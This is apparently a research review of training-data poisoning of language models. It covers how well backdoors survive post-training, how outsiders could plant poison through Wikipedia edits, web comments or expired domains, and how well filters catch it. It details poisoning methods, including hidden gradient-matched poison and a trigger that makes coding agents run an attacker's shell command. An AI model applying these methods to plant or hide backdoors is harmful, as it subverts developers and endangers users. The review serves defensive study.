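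The agents also did much less than commercial ones, answering each request with a single response in both GRPO and the tests. A commercial agent may take dozens of steps, read the output of its own commands and correct itself. More steps could give the backdoor more chances to fire, or give the model more chances to detect a command that makes no sense. The tests also left out the safeguards that commercial agents may use to check a command before it runs.

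The planted behaviour was always the same command, and the trigger was always a particular piece of text. The group says it did not test commands that adapt to the system they run on, or triggers that depend on a combination of conditions. It is most concerned about a coding agent that inserts subtle vulnerabilities suited to each program it edits. Prose poison worked by teaching the model to recall one string, and a vulnerability that fits the code being edited can't be recalled that way.

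## Why do some pretraining effects survive post-training while others fade?

The reasons are not settled, but experiments suggest four factors that may matter: whether post-training contradicts the planted behaviour, how large the model is, when the poison enters, and whether the poison contains the behaviour at all. The table compares the main results. Its last row covers *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026), in which models learned a secret reply that appears nowhere in the training data. Doses are shares of pretraining tokens unless the table gives another unit.

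| Study | Parameters | Dose | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Gibberish or prompt repetition, with a trigger | SFT, DPO | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Preferences and false facts, no trigger | SFT, DPO | Survived as a modest shift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1% | Jailbreak, with a trigger | SFT, DPO | No effect, probably never installed |
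| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Short burst of poisoned batches | Switch to German, with a trigger | SFT on examples of the opposite behaviour | Almost gone |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001% to 0.1% | Preference for one product, no trigger | SFT | Mostly gone in the larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.1% | Attacker's shell command, with a trigger | SFT, DPO, GRPO | Survived, most strongly at 4 billion |
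| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 1.7 to 8 billion | Up to 4% of the refusals in the SFT data | Jailbreak, with a trigger | DPO or PPO | Almost gone |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | 135 million to 1.4 billion | 0.003% | Random secret reply to a secret prompt | More pretraining text only | No visible loss |

Some of these comparisons were made within single studies that held most of their setup fixed. Zhang's group varied the behaviour, Graf's group varied model size and poisoning rate, and Hu's group varied model size, trigger and style of poison. But nobody gave the same poisoned model two kinds of post-training, one that contradicts the backdoor and one that doesn't, or planted the same backdoor once in pretraining and once in fine-tuning. Explanations based on contradiction or on when the backdoor was planted therefore rely on comparisons between studies that also differ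 in amount of poison, model and behaviour.

### Contradiction by the post-training data

Safety training teaches the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor teaches, but ordinary post-training data contain nothing comparable to counter backdoors that make a model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt. If post-training mainly removes what it contradicts, the jailbreak backdoor should fade while the other two survive, and the results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern.

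The contradiction in their setup was very direct, because the harmful requests in the poison and the safe responses in post-training came from the same dataset. But if pretraining never properly installed the jailbreak, as the group later concluded, its failure isn't evidence that contradiction removes backdoors.

Two experiments support the explanation better because the backdoor already worked before clean training began. In the simulated alignment by Souly and colleagues, training on examples of answering in English suppressed the switch to German. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, preference training for harmlessness shut off a jailbreak backdoor that SFT had installed. In both experiments, the clean training covered the same behaviour that the backdoor triggered.

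Other results don't fit. Graf and colleagues' SFT removed most of the planted preference for one aircraft maker over another from their larger models, although its chat and safety examples are unlikely to have compared the two. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, a jailbreak backdoor in Llama faded after training on harmless instructions alone, although the model's earlier refusal training may account for that. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* outlasted safety training meant to prevent harmful behaviour.

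It is also hard to say what counts as a contradiction. In a sense, every coherent answer in the SFT data contradicts a gibberish backdoor, but a model with that backdoor already answers coherently when the trigger is absent. A jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining is different because a base model has not learned to refuse anything. Safety training has to change how the model handles harmful requests in general, and that change could easily extend to requests with the trigger.

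This would make jailbreak backdoors unusually fragile when the poison enters during pretraining. The explanation is a conjecture, and it can't be complete, because the models in *Sequential Data Poisoning* already refused harmful requests without the trigger before DPO began, and DPO still disabled the backdoor.

If contradiction does matter, some backdoors may have survived only because the post-training was narrow. Zhang's group used general conversations and safety data, which aren't designed to teach a model to keep its prompt private. Training an assistant not to reveal its instructions would directly contradict the context extraction backdoor, but nobody has tested whether the backdoor would survive that.

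### Model size

Graf and colleagues ran the experiment that most directly measures how survival changes with size. They compared two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers by hand, all favouring the same company for reasons such as safety or cost, and put 40 of them into the poison. They then trained every model with the same SFT recipe, two passes over the chat and safety portions of Olmo 3's SFT data.

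At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the share of the effect remaining after SFT was about 40% in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. The table adds the two lower rates. Each of their cells gives the shift towards the favoured product before and after SFT, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, followed by the share that remained. The last column repeats the shares for 0.1%.

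| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 to 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 to 5.5 (58%) | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 to 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 to 5.3 (33%) | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 to 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 to 2.9 (19%) | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 to 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 to 2.7 (15%) | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 to 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 to 3.3 (18%) | 14% |

The two largest models kept about a fifth of the effect or less at every rate, and the smallest kept much more. The exact shares are unreliable, especially at 0.001%, where the three smallest models had initially shifted by only 3.0 to 6.5 points.

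SFT also nearly erased the difference between doses. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, a hundredfold increase in poison added almost 8 points to the shift before SFT but only 0.3 points after it. Extra poison would therefore have almost no lasting effect on this kind of planted preference.

Extreme repetition of the poisoned texts probably doesn't explain the poor survival. Each comparison had only 40 poisoned texts of roughly 50 tokens each, so the larger models may have memorised them without absorbing a general preference. But the model with 1.3 billion parameters kept a similarly small share of the effect at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where it would have seen each text about 26,000 times, and at 0.001%, where it would have seen each about 260 times.

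Some of the loss may also come from a change in how the questions were formatted. Before SFT, the group asked them in the same format as the poison. After SFT, it asked them in the chat template, which the poison did not use. A model could retain the preference but show it less in the chat template, which would look like removal. Asking the fine-tuned models the same questions in the poison's format would show how much of the loss came from SFT rather than the format change.

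Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors, by contrast, grew stronger with model size. They hypothesize that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. But larger models may instead learn the association better during pretraining. The base-model scores can't distinguish the two explanations, because the test used a chat format that the base models had not yet learned.

Graf's group tested its base models in a familiar format, which probably made the preference look as strong as possible before SFT. This difference between the tests could partly explain why SFT appears to weaken the planted behaviour in one study and strengthen it in the other.

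Scores after SFT and after GRPO are easier to compare because the agents know the format by then. With the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 after GRPO was 92% of its post-SFT value at 0.6 billion parameters, 93% at 1.7 billion and 101% at 4 billion. With the rare string, it was 68%, 59% and 80%. Larger agents retained slightly more at best, so most of their advantage was already present after SFT.

The studies also disagree less than their summaries suggest, because they mostly tested models of different sizes. The preference faded as models grew from 65 million to 709 million parameters, and Hu's smallest model had 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, which is within the range Hu tested, the preference that remained after SFT rose by 0.6 to 1.7 points at all three poisoning rates, too little to establish a trend. Nobody knows whether a planted preference would keep fading, level off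 or strengthen at 4 billion parameters or more.

Several other differences could explain why a preference faded and a command did not:

- The agent backdoor has a trigger that clean data rarely or never contain. The preference has none, so any clean text that mentions the two companies could shift it.
- The two groups measured different things. In Graf's comparison of answer probabilities, clean models already chose the favoured side 51% to 57% of the time, so a weak preference is hard to see against that background. A clean agent never writes the attacker's command, so even a rare success stands out.
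- The poison differed greatly in variety. Hu's prose poison combined 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles, for about half a million different documents, while each of Graf's models saw 40 texts.

Variety in the documents is a plausible reason some effects survive, because Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts carry over to other tasks better when the documents are diverse. But it can't explain why the preferences planted by Zhang and colleagues survived, since that poison also had only 40 questions for each comparison.

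Evidence from other kinds of poisoning is also mixed. Zhang et al. cite three earlier studies in which larger models were more susceptible and one that found no clear relation. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO and clean PPO brought the ASR close to zero at every size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so size had no visible effect on survival. But when the researchers also poisoned the data behind PPO, the jailbreak stayed active in the larger models and not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

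### The stage at which the poison enters

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, backdoors implanted during pretraining survived clean DPO almost unchanged. *Sequential Data Poisoning* reports the opposite for a backdoor implanted during SFT. The researchers fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 model and 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In a small share of the refusal examples, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

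Poisoning 2% of the refusals, which was only 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% with the trigger and near zero without it. This rate is the share of held-out harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, apparently judged on one response per question.

The researchers then trained the models on clean preference data from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The ASR fell to near zero in every model. In the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 2% of the refusals had given an ASR above 90% before DPO. After DPO, the ASR was 0% even when they had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

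The paper argues that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor without erasing it. Its best evidence is that flipping 5% of the preference pairs used to train PPO's reward model had almost no effect alone, but produced a strong jailbreak in the larger models when combined with the poison in SFT. PPO must therefore have built on something that remained from SFT. DPO was easier to poison. Flipping 1.5% of the pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and splitting the same amount of poison between SFT and DPO gave 100%.

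These combinations show that a backdoor can last through a poisoned stage, but not that it can last through a clean one. In a more direct test, the researchers poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with the poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return, which suggests that clean DPO had removed most of what the poisoned reward model could have revived. "Deactivated" may therefore understate DPO's effect.

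These results don't show that backdoors last longer because they enter during pretraining. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* was a jailbreak, and the clean data directly contradicted it by teaching harmlessness. Hu's group tested a shell command backdoor, which its DPO data on conversational safety contradicted only weakly. Its DPO stage was also very light. The doses differed too, with 90 poisoned examples in one case and about half a million poisoned documents in the other. The degree of contradiction, the dose or the strength of the DPO stage could each produce the same contrast, even if the stage of entry had no effect.

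A fair comparison would need the same behaviour planted both during and after pretraining. The jailbreak backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tried to plant in pretraining could have served in this comparison, but it probably never installed, so it can't show what clean DPO does to a working one. Results for backdoors planted after pretraining also vary too much to support a general rule, since those in *Sleeper Agents* largely survived and others survived only in part.

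The stage at which a model is poisoned could still matter. Zhang's group argues that learning from scratch may differ significantly from fine-tuning a finished model. A model poisoned during pretraining learns the backdoor while it is learning everything else, so removing the backdoor might disturb other things the model knows. Nobody has tested that idea. *Sequential Data Poisoning* leaves for future work the case where one attacker poisons pretraining and another poisons post-training. If the second attack can revive a backdoor that would otherwise have faded, tests of pretraining poison with clean post-training would understate the risk.

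### Poison that does not contain the behaviour

In most of these experiments, the poison demonstrates or describes the planted behaviour, but the poison Bouaziz and colleagues used does neither. Their method is meant to let dataset owners prove that a developer trained on their data. The owner adds poison that teaches any model trained on the dataset to answer a secret prompt with a secret reply. The prompt is a string of random tokens, 256 in the main experiments, and the reply is one to ten random tokens. Neither appears in the training data, so a developer who searched it for the reply would find nothing.

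The method works because every training text pushes a model's parameters in some direction. The group calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and reply would push them, then looked for other texts whose combined push points the same way. The search maximises

cos( ∇L(secret), Σ ∇L(poisonᵢ) ),

where L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L is its gradient, which determines how training on that text changes the parameters. A cosine of 1 means that the poison and the secret push in exactly the same direction. The search needs a model that has already had some pretraining, but the poison also works on new models that start from different random parameters, including models of other sizes.

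The group trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The two smaller models trained on 5 billion tokens and the largest on 10 billion, and 0.003% of those tokens were poison (150,000 and 300,000 tokens). To test a model, the group gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the reply was among the model's 20 most probable choices at that point. A model trained without the poison would pass for about 0.04% of tokens. When the reply was five tokens long, the poisoned models passed for 20%, 80% and 100% of tokens, from smallest to largest.

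The two smaller models were trained on the same amount of poison, so the difference between 20% and 80% is direct evidence that the larger of the two learned the secret better. The largest model was trained on twice as much poison, which may have helped it. These results only concern how well the models learned the secret, so they don't show that larger models forget less.

The group did not test whether the backdoors survive SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning, and it names post-training as future work. It did train the poisoned models on a further 1 billion clean tokens, which it calls fine-tuning. These tokens came from the same kind of text as the original corpus, so the test is closer to continued pretraining than to the training that produces an assistant. The scores afterwards were still 20%, 80% and 100%.

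The test may be too coarse to detect a moderate loss. With a five-token reply, the score for one secret can change only in steps of 20 points, and a token that falls from first place to twentieth still passes. The German-switching backdoor did fade in the clean-pretraining tests by Souly and colleagues, but those tests used at least 3.6 billion clean tokens and measured what the model wrote.

If post-training removes planted behaviour by contradicting it, this secret should survive well, because ordinary conversations contain nothing like a long string of random tokens. The prediction is less clear if poison has to be varied or has to state a rule in prose. Running one of these models through a standard SFT recipe would test this and take little compute, since the largest took only about 128 GPU-hours to pretrain.

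The poison in *Winter Soldier* does not contain the secret, but it is visibly odd text because Graf and colleagues did not try to disguise it. Their description of it as benign-looking pretraining data is therefore misleading. In their tests, a quality classifier or a perplexity filter could remove it before training.

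## Could an outsider get enough poisoned text into a training corpus?

The pretraining experiments described so far all began with the poison already in the corpus. An outsider would first have to get poisoned text onto a page that a crawler visits, and then get it through the steps that turn raw web pages into training data. Published estimates suggest that a determined outsider could get a few hundred poisoned documents into a training corpus, and perhaps many thousands. They don't support the claim that an outsider could supply 0.1% of a modern corpus, the main poisoning rate in the experiments on whether backdoors survive post-training. The estimates haven't been tested on the live web, because that would mean vandalising other people's sites.

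### Wikipedia

Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia released at regular intervals. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before volunteers undo it.

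"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated, without making any edits, how often a malicious edit would end up in a Wikipedia snapshot. For each article, it used 18 months of editing records to combine the chance that an edit would arrive before the article was copied with the chance that nobody would have undone it by then. About a third of reversals took more than an hour. The average chance of success was 6.5% for English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were more exposed than English.

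The estimate is cautious about timing and allows only one attempt per article. But it leaves out limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses, which Carlini and colleagues say would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%. As a defense, they proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' reversals before releasing it. By their figures, editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

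Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that their dose of 0.1% was practical. Their preprint puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the OLMo pretraining data and concludes that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone. The 4.3% is probably a mistake. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents the corpus, lists 4.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. The figures in *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), counted with a different tokenizer, also give 0.14%. On these numbers, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.009% of the corpus, which is a thirtieth of the preprint's 0.27% and less than a tenth of the 0.1% dose.

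Even the 0.009% figure holds only if the attacker replaces whole articles, because the 6.5% is a share of articles, not of tokens. An attacker who added one paragraph to a long article would poison a much smaller share of the text. The make-up of Dolma shows that shares of articles and tokens can differ widely.

| Source in Dolma | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85.5% | 81.0% |
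| Reddit | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| Scientific papers | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Books | 0.001% | 0.2% |

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, according to Graf and colleagues. Older corpora relied on it more. Carlini and colleagues report that it made up 1.5% of the Pile and estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.1% of the Pile.

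The correction matters much less if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Dolma contains 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5% of those is about 400,000. At the estimated success rate, an attacker would need fewer than 4,000 edits to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. The estimate treats each edit as an isolated piece of vandalism, so it doesn't show whether Wikipedia's editors would let that many similar edits through.

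### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, so Graf and colleagues simulated what would happen to poisoned text left in public comment sections. They took saved pages that already had comments, replaced the comments with short questions and answers like those in their training experiment, and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3. They also posted comments, but only on test sites running on their own machines, to check that a crawler would pick up the text.

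The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open corpora. Of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. The next table shows what happens to a million such pages at each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
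| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page scores well enough on a quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5%, and a given page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the corpus with its poison. The paper's introduction gives this chance as 0.15%, but its measurements multiply to 0.13%, which is also the figure in its main analysis.

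Most of the loss in filtering has little to do with the poison. The original comments passed the last three steps 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, because the filters evaluate whole pages. The group also had GPT-4.1 act as an attacker and rewrite a comment after each rejection, but survival did not rise significantly over successive rounds. This helps developers because an attacker gains little by polishing the wording, but it also means that the filters do little to detect the poison.

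At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to attempt about 190,000 pages drawn at random from the crawl. Because 96.6% of those pages have no comments, only about 6,300 comments would have to appear.

### What the estimate leaves out

The attack is also harder than these figures imply because the 3.4% includes pages that show comments but don't let strangers post them. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let visitors post without creating an account. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page.

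The sample also doesn't account for timing, because it included only pages that a crawler had already saved. A poisoned comment would enter the corpus only if the crawler came back after the comment went up and before a moderator deleted it, and the developer used that crawl. Soldaini and colleagues used 25 of the 97 crawls available when they built Dolma. A comment that stays up for years has several chances to be included.

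The biggest problem is that the threshold of 250 documents may not apply to short comments. It comes from a backdoor that produces gibberish, with poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each, while the 0.13% comes from fluent comments averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Nobody has tested an attack that combines the two. If tokens matter more than documents, 250 comments would supply about 12,500 tokens, far fewer than the 168,000 that failed to install the gibberish backdoor. Matching the 420,000 tokens that worked would take 8,400 comments in the finished corpus, and so more than 200,000 on the web, which would be a large spam campaign but not an unprecedented one.

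Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of documents to show that comments could reach more of the corpus than all of Wikipedia. Reaching 0.13% would require the attacker to comment on every page that allows comments, and that figure includes pages where only a small part of the text is poison. Web pages in Dolma average about 660 tokens, so if 0.13% of the pages in a corpus each carried a 50-token comment, only about 0.01% of the tokens would be poison. Wikipedia and comment sections therefore both fall about ten times short of the 0.1% dose, even if an attacker exploits them fully.

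Anyone can also post on Reddit, publish code on GitHub or run a website, and Dolma contains all three kinds of text. Neither Carlini's group nor Graf's estimated how much text planted this way would survive. An attacker who controls a whole page could fill it with poison and so avoid the problem of short comments, but the crawler would have to find the page and the developer would have to keep it.

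### Advertisements

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements through automated exchanges doesn't work as a way to get poisoned text into a training corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, and 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts and Common Crawl does not run them. They found no text advertisements.

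They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most ad slots filled, but three-quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was all either links that Google generates when no advertisement is available or stray program code. The group did not test sponsored articles, which appear as ordinary text but need the publisher's approval.

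### Rewriting the web

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four kinds of poison that Zhang's group used. They planted each kind in at least 257 documents and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
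| Gibberish on a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt on a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak on a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Preference for one company | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting almost eliminated the gibberish backdoor, which has the best evidence of surviving post-training. The harmful answers in the jailbreak poison survived in 70% of documents, but the triggers mostly did not, and without its trigger the poison is only objectionable text. About two-thirds of the planted preferences survived, since a faithful paraphrase keeps a document's claims, and about half of those kept their original question-and-answer format.

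This test did not include the poison that worked best on finished agents, which was prose stating a link between an ordinary word and a command. That prose resembles the planted preferences more than the gibberish, so the link it states might well survive rewriting. The exact command might not, and the backdoor needs both. Rewriting also protects developers only if they leave the original pages out of the training mix.

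### What filters catch

Developers filter web text to improve its quality, so any effect on poisoned text is incidental. Soldaini and colleagues began with 175 terabytes of web pages and had 28 left after removing non-English pages and paragraphs that recur across many pages. Deleting the repeated paragraphs, mainly headers and navigation menus, removed about 70% of all paragraphs. They then applied quality rules, such as dropping paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, and used classifiers to remove hateful and sexual content.

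Deduplication should catch identical text posted in many places, but it would miss Zhang's gibberish and Hu's prose, which varied between documents. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, but it made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. They did not test a filter for repeated paragraphs, which might catch more of the copied comments.

Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some of the gibberish poison and toxicity filters to catch some of the jailbreak poison. They think fluent poison, such as planted preferences and repeated prompts, would get past most filters. They also note that filters can miss parts of a corpus, since the OLMo developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity. Their predictions are informed guesses, because they did not run their poison through any filter.

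Tests of filtering on smaller datasets are discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones and ran several detectors on the questions, the answers and both together. Most combinations caught none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 (1 would mean catching every poisoned example with no false alarms) and still missed most of the poison. Poison made up about 2% of that dataset, a far higher share than an outsider could manage in pretraining. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that poisoned fine-tuning data can survive filtering, and its tests included a defender who knew exactly what the attack was.

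Filters that compare documents with one another may be more promising. The poisoned examples in an attack have to push the model in the same direction, so they should share some pattern even if each looks harmless alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) searches for such patterns in collections of captioned images. Without needing to know how much of the data was poisoned, it suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some competing filters. The paper lists attackers who adapt to the filter as a remaining weakness, and its tests don't cover text corpora.

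The indirect poison of Bouaziz and colleagues never contains the planted behaviour, so a filter that looks for that behaviour would miss it. Quality filters can remove the poison because it looks odd, but the method may also work with text that looks normal.

### Why a small count makes filtering hard

If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus, even a mediocre filter would help a lot. An attacker who needed 0.1% of Dolma's 4.4 billion documents would have to get 4.4 million past the filter. If the filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant 44 million, which is probably impossible. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker would have to plant only 2,500 to get past the same filter.

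The filter's recall, the share of poisoned documents it catches, therefore has to be very high. If n poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, n(1 − r) get through. In Souly's experiments, runs with 100 poisoned documents never installed the backdoor. To let through at most 100, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/n.

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Recall needed |
|---|---|
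| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

The filters in the comment study removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments. That would be high recall for a detector, but an attacker could offset it by posting about 18 times as many comments. Filters can miss a larger share of the poison and still stop attacks that implant harder behaviours, because those attacks need many more documents.

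Developers can at least tolerate false alarms. A filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of Dolma would discard 4.4 million good documents, a trivial number next to what the developers had already removed. But nobody could read that many documents to check for an attack, so the developers might remove the poison without ever learning that it was there.

Blocking a route into the corpus can work better than trying to detect poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments before converting pages to text, which would remove poisoned comments whether or not they look suspicious. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. Site owners could help by requiring accounts and moderating posts, and a change to WordPress, which runs about 85% of the pages with comments in the group's count, could reach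 many sites at once. These measures don't protect sources made up entirely of user posts. Developers could drop such sources, but dropping Reddit would have removed 8.6% of Dolma's documents.

### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks that used expired domains, and wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Some datasets, mainly of images, are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files from those addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. For either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions of images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images. The group bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

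The researchers checked whether anyone had done so by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed since collection. They found one in a dataset of 3.3 million images, owned by a speculator who was serving advertisements, and none in a dataset of about 400 million images. The search covered only images and this one route, and it ended in 2022, so it provides no evidence about text corpora or later campaigns. Six datasets now include digital fingerprints of their files so that users can detect changes.

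Outsiders could have many motives for poisoning training data. Publishers might want a trigger that makes a model output gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues mention companies that would profit from chatbots recommending their products. Graf and colleagues modelled their attacker on propaganda campaigns, which already spread text across many sites to influence human readers.

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so one that repeats such a campaign's claims may have found them online without the model itself having changed. To prove that the campaign had changed the model through training, an investigator would need to question the model with search turned off and compare it with an earlier version whose training data predate the campaign. Even a clear difference might come from news reports about the campaign, which would also enter the corpus.

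The Olmo models allow a better test because their training data are public. Researchers could search the corpus for a campaign's pages, count how many got through the filters, and then test whether the model had learned their claims. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models whose developers keep the data private. A backdoor would be even harder to find without knowing the trigger, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

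## How do these findings change the threat model for developers?

The findings add outsiders who can only post text on the web to the people who could plant a backdoor in a commercial model. Developers could once assume that such an outsider would need to post an unmanageable amount of text, and that post-training would remove any planted behaviour. The first assumption fails for simple backdoors, and the second fails for several kinds of planted behaviour in small models. But nobody has demonstrated serious harm from an amount of poisoned text that an outsider could realistically place.

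### Who could plant a backdoor

In the threat model that *Sleeper Agents* called poisoning, someone deliberately gives a model a hidden conditional behaviour, and the developer's safety training fails to remove it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as having learned a conditional instruction that stays dormant until the trigger appears.

*Sleeper Agents* also discussed a second threat, in which a model forms a goal of its own during training and hides it until it can act. The pretraining experiments are not evidence that this happens, because in each of them a person chose the behaviour and wrote or computed the documents that taught it, and a model that produces random characters after a trigger string isn't pursuing a goal. At most, the experiments bear on whether post-training removes behaviour that never appears during post-training,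 and training might affect a goal quite differently from a memorised string.

Four kinds of people could poison a model. No study compares them directly, so the costs and some of the survival estimates below are judgements.

| Actor | Access needed | Cost | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous author of web text | A page that a crawler visits and the filters keep | Small for a few hundred documents, a large campaign for harder behaviours | Good for gibberish at 1 million tokens, poor for commands at low doses, unknown for a few hundred documents |
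| Data supplier | A contract to write or sell training data | Small, since about 30 to 1,000 examples can be enough in fine-tuning | Mixed, because later clean training removed some backdoors almost completely and others only in part |
| Insider at the developer | The data or code of a training stage | Little effort, but a high personal risk | Probably better than a supplier's, since an insider knows what training comes later |
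| Publisher of altered weights | A place to release the model | A short fine-tuning run | High, since users may do no further training |

The pretraining experiments mainly concern an attacker who publishes text anonymously. Their results also apply to a malicious company that sells pretraining text, which has an advantage over the anonymous attacker because the developer will certainly use its text.

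Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such an attack less than that of poisoning the web. The pretraining experiments give only a rough lower bound on the threat from insiders, because an insider could also poison a later stage of training.

Microsoft's work addresses the threat from publishers of altered weights. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contain no code to find. A publisher does not need to poison a web corpus, so the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents hardly changes this threat.

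### Does scale favour the attacker?

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow. A larger corpus gives the attacker more places to put text, while the number of documents the attacker needs stays about the same.

Suppose an attacker can write a share s of a corpus of N documents. If the backdoor needs a fixed share f, the attack works when s ≥ f, whatever the size of the corpus. If it needs a fixed number K of documents, the attack works when sN ≥ K, which is easier to meet as N grows. With K = 250, an attacker who writes one document in a million would fail in a corpus of 10 million documents, where they would have only ten, but succeed in a corpus the size of Dolma, where they would have 4,400.

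The experiments support only one part of this argument, that K barely grows. Poisoning gets easier only if s also holds steady, which depends on where the extra text comes from. s would hold roughly steady if developers crawled more pages that strangers can write on. An attacker who can reach only one forum places the same number of documents however large the corpus becomes, so growth neither helps nor hurts that attacker. Developers can also expand a corpus with text that strangers can't change, such as licensed books, which would lower s.

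*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from much larger corpora than those in Souly's study. The team, at the French public research institute Inria, trained French-English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted two harmless backdoors in every model, one that switches from English to French and one that switches to German. Each backdoor used 25,600 poisoned samples, and the model saw each sample once.

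After training, the group tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents, apparently with one continuation each. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest, and the German trigger was within two percentage points of it in each model. So a backdoor can be installed even when the poisoned data is diluted in trillions of tokens. These models were also trained far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal point, with more than 80 tokens per parameter for the largest and over 1,000 for the smallest.

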